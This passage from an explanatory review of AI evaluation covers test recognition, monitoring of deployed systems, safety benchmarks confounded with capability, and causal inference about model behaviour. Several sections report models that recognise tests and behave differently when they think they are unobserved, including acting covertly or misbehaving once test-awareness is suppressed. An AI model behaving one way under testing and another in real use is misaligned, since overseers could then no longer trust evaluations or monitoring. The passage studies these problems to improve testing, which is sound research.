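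3. On 16 April, it told the models to keep their final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

All three changes were in the harness, and developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. Several weeks of testing had found no harm from the length limit, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop. As in 2025, the company couldn't at first tell the complaints from the usual variation in user feedback. Both accounts come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't easily check them.

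Complete failures are much easier to notice than slightly worse answers, because a rejected request produces an error that software can count. OpenAI (2026) describes a 20-minute outage on 12 February in which successful ChatGPT requests fell by about 35% at the worst point.

### Whether models can recognise a test

Evaluations may also fail to represent real use because models can distinguish between the two. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested how well 12 models could classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

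Part of that success may come from differences that have little to do with testing. Agents produced 24% of the evaluation transcripts and 44% of the real ones, and the rest were chats. Because of this difference, a rule that labeled every chat a test and everything else real would score 0.60. The writing style of the model in the transcript matters too. In a smaller experiment with only real conversations, the model's identity explained 11% of the variance in the ratings, and all the judges rated Claude's transcripts the most like real use. Li and colleagues partly correct for this second problem.

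A model that can classify a transcript when someone asks may not think about the question while it works. Testers therefore also count how often models mention unprompted that they may be in a test. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on two Claude models:

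| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested without a prompt | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Someone who counted only the unprompted remarks would conclude that the newer model recognised fewer tests. But the first row doesn't give the true rate either, because the question itself may prompt a model to consider something it hadn't before.

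Researchers with access to a model's internal states can look there for signs that it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a signal in six open models that separated evaluation prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. At least 94% of each model's answers did not mention a test, and the signal barely predicted which answers did, with correlations below 0.19. Either the models recognise tests without mentioning them, or the signal mostly tracks how the prompts are written. The second explanation is possible because the evaluation prompts came from published benchmarks and the real ones from chat logs, and these sources differ in many ways.

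### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The evidence on behaviour is mixed, and much of it is drawn here from summaries in later papers, not from the original studies. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal states to suppress remarks about being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it. According to Donnelly and colleagues, other researchers found that models often behave more safely when they mention being tested, and that adding or removing such remarks in a model's reasoning changes how often it acts covertly.

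Other effects are small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between the two contexts compared. It also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on its behaviour. The studies used different models and kinds of behaviour, so these results don't contradict one another, but they do mean that a tester can't assume a standard correction for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

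A model may behave better because it is being tested, or worse because it treats actions in a simulation as having no real consequences.

Even a small gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use limits what consistent test results can prove. Suppose a model passes 1,000 safety tests in a row. If the tests represent real use, its failure rate is below about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. If the model recognises 900 of them as tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the limit rises to about 3%. If it recognises all of them, the results set no limit on its failure rate when it believes the situation is real, and more tests of the same kind don't change this.

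Developers can look for signs that a model distinguishes tests from real use by comparing how often it mentions being tested in each. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports similar rates except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. In those tests, the model sometimes remarked on the attempt, which its developers consider useful. Similar rates are reassuring, but they don't rule out that the model recognizes tests without saying so.

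### What operators can monitor

Monitoring a system in use avoids the need to guess whether a test resembles real use. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), NIST collected practitioners' views at three workshops and reviewed 87 papers. The report divides monitoring into six kinds. The table lists only some of the obstacles.

| Kind | Question | An obstacle |
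|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers for real requests are often late, expensive or unavailable |
| Operations | Is the service steady across its infrastructure? | Logs are scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to its users, and of high quality? | Users ignore surveys, or only unhappy ones reply |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Some systems seem to act differently under monitoring |
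| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | The rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people? | Reports of single incidents can miss harm spread thinly over thousands of people |

Rao and colleagues also describe a conflict between privacy and visibility, which Anthropic's engineers ran into in 2025. Their report records what practitioners find difficult but doesn't measure how well any monitoring method works.

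The security obstacle is less serious if monitoring covers all use, because the observed behaviour is then the model's actual behaviour in use, even if monitoring has influenced it. The problem returns if an operator monitors only some conversations and the model can tell which ones.

Real requests don't come with correct answers, but an operator can have people mark the responses to a random sample of them. With 400 requests and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 4 points. A sample of that size can reveal a serious decline, but not a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. Rerunning a fixed set of questions at the same time helps explain a change in accuracy. If accuracy falls on the real requests but not on the fixed set, the requests may have become harder. But the fixed questions have to go through the same product that customers use. In spring 2026, a tester who sent them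 straight to Claude's programming interface would have seen none of the three problems in Claude Code.

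## What consistency can show about causes

To fix a fault, a developer has to know what causes it, but a pattern of stable or unstable scores often fits several causes equally well. A study can generally rule out more of these causes if the researchers changed something themselves as well as comparing scores.

### Two behaviours with one cause

Two scores can be correlated across models because a third factor, called a *confounder*, influences both. Suppose a researcher scores many models for honesty and for refusing harmful requests, and finds a correlation of 0.90. General capability could produce this correlation even if training a model to be honest had no effect on how often it refuses. If each score has a correlation of 0.95 with capability and nothing else links them, their correlation with each other will be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

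The *partial correlation* is what remains after the researcher subtracts from each score the part that a straight line predicts from the confounder. If x and y are the two scores and z is capability, then

partial correlation = [r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)] / √[(1 − r(xz)²) × (1 − r(yz)²)]

In the example, the numerator is 0.9025 − 0.9025, so the partial correlation is zero. If honesty and refusal had correlated at 0.95 instead, the partial correlation would have been 0.0475 / 0.0975, or 0.49, which is substantial. With 20 models, though, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.95 runs from 0.88 to 0.98. That range includes 0.9025, so it would hardly be possible to distinguish the two cases from the data.

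### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this confounder in safety benchmarks. They gave 26 chat models twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. Their capability score was the first principal component of the results, the weighted sum of test scores that varied most between models, which accounted for 71% of the variance. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this capability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

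| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral judgement in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safety rules | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

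Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" to describe presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

Ren and colleagues interpret a high correlation as a sign that the benchmark probably measures capability, but the correlation alone can't show that. More capable models may really be more truthful, or the companies that spend most on capability may also spend most on safety. Ren and colleagues allow for the first possibility and argue that, if so, researchers should work on other problems, since this one will shrink as models improve. Whichever explanation is right, a higher score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that a developer has done anything specific to make its model safer.

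For calibration, the definition of the Brier score explains the correlation. The score averages the squared difference between stated confidence and the result, and it equals a calibration error plus a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% confident, while another is right 60% of the time and always says 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.24 (lower is better). On MMLU, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for Brier scores and 0.20 for a measure of the calibration error alone. Rabanser and colleagues include the Brier score in their overall reliability score for agents, so the overall score can rise with accuracy even if calibration doesn't improve.

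### Other common causes

Benchmarks can also correlate because they score answers in the same way. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ranked 53 models on 48 usable benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept it is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or bias. For reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they tested whether a shared concept or a shared answer format better predicted how strongly two benchmarks correlated. When they sorted the benchmarks into three formats, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they sorted them only by whether they use a language-model judge, the coefficient rose to 0.526 for format and fell to −0.058 for concept. One possible reason is that judges give high scores to the same style of answer whatever the subject.

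Desai and colleagues also found that accuracy on BBQ, a popular test of social bias, correlates more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. In a typical BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Ren and colleagues had found a similar problem with the BBQ questions whose text does give the answer, where the correlation with capability was 0.77.

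A common cause can also push two scores in opposite directions. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too, which general caution would explain. As a result, their scores for refusing harmful requests had a strong negative correlation with their scores for avoiding needless refusals.

### What adjustment leaves behind

Desai and colleagues didn't adjust for general capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, adjusted for it on three agent-safety benchmarks, using a combined score from MMLU and GPQA. One of the three, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can get a good safety score through incompetence. The safest of the 18 models that completed all three benchmarks was Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of the weakest on GPQA.

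After the adjustment, AgentHarm scores still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test, although the interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result suggests that they give consistent results for that behaviour, not that either measures safety in general. None of the three safety benchmarks had a detectable correlation with success at ordinary customer-service tasks after the adjustment, but with about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

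Small samples can also produce correlations by chance. R-Judge tests whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents. With seven models, it seemed to conflict with AgentHarm: the correlation between AgentHarm safety and the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model correctly identified was −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

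Adjustment removes only the confounder the researcher has measured, and only as well as she has measured it. Return to the two behaviours that each correlate at 0.95 with capability and have no other link, and suppose her capability score has a reliability of 0.8:

1. Its correlation with each behaviour is 0.95 × √0.8, or 0.85.
2. The behaviours still correlate with each other at 0.90.
3. The partial correlation is (0.9025 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722), or 0.65, when it should be zero.

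MMLU and GPQA also test knowledge and scientific reasoning, not skill with tools, so a link between two agent benchmarks may come from a skill that MMLU and GPQA don't measure. Other causes are also possible. Wang and colleagues compared models from seven developers and found that, after adjusting for capability, which developer made a model accounted for about 34% of the variation in one safety ranking and 57% in another. Differences in safety training could explain this, but developers also differ in many other ways.

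Adjusting for capability can also remove a real effect. If better reasoning makes models safer because they foresee more harm, subtracting everything that capability predicts removes the effect the researcher is looking for. Whether to adjust depends on what she thinks causes what, and she can't determine that from the correlations.

### What a random edit identifies

A tester who edits a prompt knows which factor came first. If she randomly assigns each item to the original or the edited prompt, the two groups of items differ only by chance, apart from the edit, so the difference between their average scores estimates the edit's average effect. With language models she can usually do better by running both versions of every item, since nothing carries over from one conversation to a new one.

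The average effect can be zero even if the edit changes many answers. It also applies only to the model, items and surrounding prompt she used.

An edit usually changes several things at once. A politer prompt, for instance, is often longer. A *factorial design* varies the features separately and tests every combination. In this invented example, the figures are percentages of correct answers:

| | Short prompt | Long prompt |
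|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80 | 74 |
| Polite | 80 | 68 |

A tester who compared only the short plain prompt with the long polite one would see a drop of 12 points and might blame politeness. The full table gives a different picture:

1. Making the prompt longer costs 6 points if it is plain and 12 if it is polite, an average of 9.
2. Making it polite costs nothing if it is short and 6 points if it is long, an average of 3.
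3. The difference between those two costs of politeness, 6 points, is the *interaction*. Politeness does harm only in long prompts.

The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so ten features require 1,024 prompts. Testers can run a carefully chosen fraction of them, but then they can't separate some interactions from other effects. Even a full design can't completely separate politeness from the words that express it. If every polite prompt contains "please", the effect may come from that word rather than from politeness. Varying the polite phrases across prompts reduces the problem.

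### Which process inside the model carries the effect

A factorial design shows which features of the prompt affect the answer, but not how the model processes them to produce a different one. Researchers with access to a model's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers, can intervene on those as well as on the prompt. In *activation patching*, they copy activations from one run into another and see whether the answer changes.

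Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 under the original wording and 0.3 under a new one. A researcher saves one layer's activations from the first run, then runs the model on the new wording with that layer's activations replaced by the saved ones. If the probability of "Canberra" rises to 0.75, the patch has restored (0.75 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 75%, of the difference. The layer therefore carries enough information to produce most of the effect.

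Patching gives stronger evidence than a correlation between a signal and behaviour, because the model may never use the correlated signal. But two parts of a model may each be able to produce the effect, so the percentages for different parts can add up to more than 100. A patch can also put the model into a state that no real prompt would produce.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes a well-known experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the model's activations. When they edited those activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match, even for boards unlike any in the training data. This shows that the model uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves.

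### Equal scores from different models

Without such interventions, researchers often have to infer from a model's scores what it relies on. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed why this is difficult. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere.

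They introduce the problem with a model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of cases grows at a rate equal to the infection rate minus the recovery rate, so the first weeks of data reveal only the difference between the two:

| | Infection rate per day | Recovery rate per day | Early growth per day | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 15% |
| Version 2 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 36% |

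Both versions fit the early data equally well, and collecting more early data of the same kind doesn't help. (The numbers here are invented, but they follow from the standard equations.)

D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in real classifiers. They trained dozens of copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. The copies' accuracy was almost identical on the usual test photos but varied many times as much on pixelated ones. The team found similar differences in medical and language models. Similar scores on the usual tests therefore don't show that two models work in the same way. The remedy is to add *stress tests*, which change the data in ways that would expose a difference.

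### From invariance to causes

Changing the data can also help identify what causes something in the world. In 2016 the statisticians Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed a method called *invariant causal prediction*. It assumes that when other parts of a system change, an outcome's relation to its direct causes stays the same, but its relation to its consequences may change.

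Suppose study time affects pupils' test scores, and teachers rate the pupils based on those scores. A researcher has data from three schools but doesn't know what causes what. In the second school, the teachers' ratings are more erratic. In the third, study time varies more from pupil to pupil. She tries to predict test scores from each possible set of variables and checks whether the relation is the same in all three schools.

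| Used to predict the test score | School 1 | School 2 | School 3 | Same everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (variance of the scores) | 2 | 2 | 5 | No |
| Study time (slope) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Teacher's rating (slope) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.83 | No |
| Both (slope for the rating) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | No |

The method keeps only the variables that appear in every set that passes. Here only one set passes, so the method selects study time. The teacher's rating can be an excellent predictor within one school, but the relation no longer holds when the ratings become noisier.

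With only the first two schools, the top row would also pass, since the variance of the scores is 2 in both. No variable appears in both passing sets, so the method would identify no causes. It is designed so that, if its assumptions hold and the researcher uses tests at the usual 95% level, there is at least a 95% chance that everything it identifies is a real cause. But it can miss causes if the environments don't differ enough. The basic version assumes that nothing hidden influences both the outcome and its predictors, and that the changes between environments don't alter the outcome directly. A school that marked its tests more strictly would violate the second assumption.

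### What a perfectly robust agent must know

Unlike Peters and his co-authors, who start from data, Richens and Everitt, at Google DeepMind, start from an agent's behaviour. They conclude that an agent that copes with change must have learned a *causal model*, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. With such a model, one can calculate what would happen if someone forced a variable to take a particular value.

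They measure success by *regret*, the difference between the agent's expected score and the best possible one in the same conditions. Their theorem says that if an agent has zero regret under a large enough set of changes, its choices determine the causal model of everything that affects its score. It holds under these assumptions:

1. The agent's choice doesn't affect the part of the world that determines its score. This is true of a forecaster but not of a driver.
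2. No single choice is best in all circumstances.
3. The agent performs well under every *local intervention* on every relevant variable, and under every random mixture of these. A local intervention sets or transforms one variable without reference to the others.
4. The agent knows which intervention has taken place. This makes its task easier, so whatever it needs to know here, it would also need if it had to detect the change itself.

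The theorem applies to "almost all" such problems. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the outcome varies but never its average.

The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent guesses whether a lawn is wet and earns one point for a correct guess. The lawn is wet 80% of the time when the sprinkler is on and 10% of the time when it is off. A tester knows the scoring rule but not these percentages, and she sees only the agent's guesses.

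1. She forces the sprinkler on with probability q, and otherwise forces the lawn to be dry. The chance that the lawn is wet is 0.8q.
2. The agent should switch from "dry" to "wet" when 0.8q passes 0.5, which happens at q = 0.625.
3. She tries many values of q, finds the switch at 0.625, and calculates 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.
4. She then forces the sprinkler off with probability q, and otherwise forces the lawn to be wet. The chance of a wet lawn is 1 − 0.9q, so the agent switches at q = 0.556, and she calculates 1 − 0.5 / 0.556 = 0.1.

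The two results differ, so the tester knows that the sprinkler affects the lawn and by how much, even though the agent never stated a probability. The general proof applies the same method to one variable at a time while holding the others fixed, and it can recover relations between variables that the agent never observes.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also prove a version that allows limited regret, which is how far an agent's expected score falls short of the best possible. If regret can be as high as 0.05, the agent can switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, and the tester's estimate of the 80% can range from 76% to 84%. When regret is small, the possible error grows in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing from the recovered diagram. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out choices with low regret.

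Here, "learned" means only that the agent's choices under all these interventions contain the same information as a causal model. That doesn't show that the agent stores a causal diagram, can explain it, or consults it when deciding.

### Agents that act over several steps

The first assumption excludes most agents, because their actions change the world they act in. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation* (2025), by Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan, extends the result to such agents.

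Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, take another approach. Their agent can see the full state of its environment, whose rules stay fixed, and pursues goals made up of several steps. If it succeeds often enough at a wide range of these goals, its choices determine how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. For a transition with probability P, the error in the recovered value is at most

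√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the largest number of steps in a goal, and δ limits how far the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. If goals have up to 101 steps and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, an estimate of a 0.5 probability can be off by at most 0.10. An estimate of a 0.01 probability can be off by 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may have learned almost nothing about rare events.

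The proof again relies on choices between two options. A tester might give the agent a goal that it can reach either by making an action work at most 30 times in 100 tries or by making it work more than 30 times. The agent's choice shows which outcome it considers more likely, and repeating the offer with other numbers narrows down the action's probability of success. This doesn't work for an agent that pursues only immediate results, because its choices show which action is most likely to succeed but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on immediate goals places no useful limits on the probabilities.

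The recovered model predicts the effects of actions but doesn't necessarily show which features of a state are responsible for them, so it is less detailed than the causal diagram in the earlier theorem.

### Why passing benchmarks is not enough

The first theorem requires good performance under all changes, and a set of benchmarks covers only a few, so a language model's good results on many benchmarks are not enough to apply it. Suppose the tester in the lawn example tries only q = 0.5 and q = 0.75, and the agent guesses correctly both times. Its guesses would have been the same whether the lawn were wet 70% or 95% of the time with the sprinkler on, so she can infer only that the figure is between 67% and 100%. An agent that had memorised the two answers would also pass, without knowing anything about sprinklers. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes still requires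 some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

Benchmarks also tend to change many things at once, whereas the proof depends on changing one variable while controlling the others. Some benchmarks hardly test the change they are meant to test. Bell and colleagues measured how much an ordinarily trained model's accuracy varied between groups of images on benchmarks for spurious features. The standard deviation was 12.7 points on Waterbirds but only 0.7 on ImageNetBG, which is meant to test reliance on backgrounds. A good result on ImageNetBG is therefore weak evidence that a method works, because an ordinarily trained model also does about equally well on every group.

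A failure can be more informative, but the tester first has to establish regret, meaning that the agent did worse than it could have. A lower score isn't enough to show this. If an intervention makes the lawn wet exactly half the time, even a perfect agent will be right only half the time. An agent that does worse than it could have lacks at least one of three things, though the failure alone doesn't show which: an accurate causal model, knowledge of what has changed, or the ability to turn that knowledge into the right choice.

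The data may not show what has changed either. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) gives the example of a fair coin that starts to come up heads 75% of the time. Half of the tails may have become heads, or all the tails may have become heads while half of the heads became tails. Both changes produce the same totals, and only a record of what each flip would have been without the change can distinguish them. A tester gets something close to that record by running the same items before and after a change.
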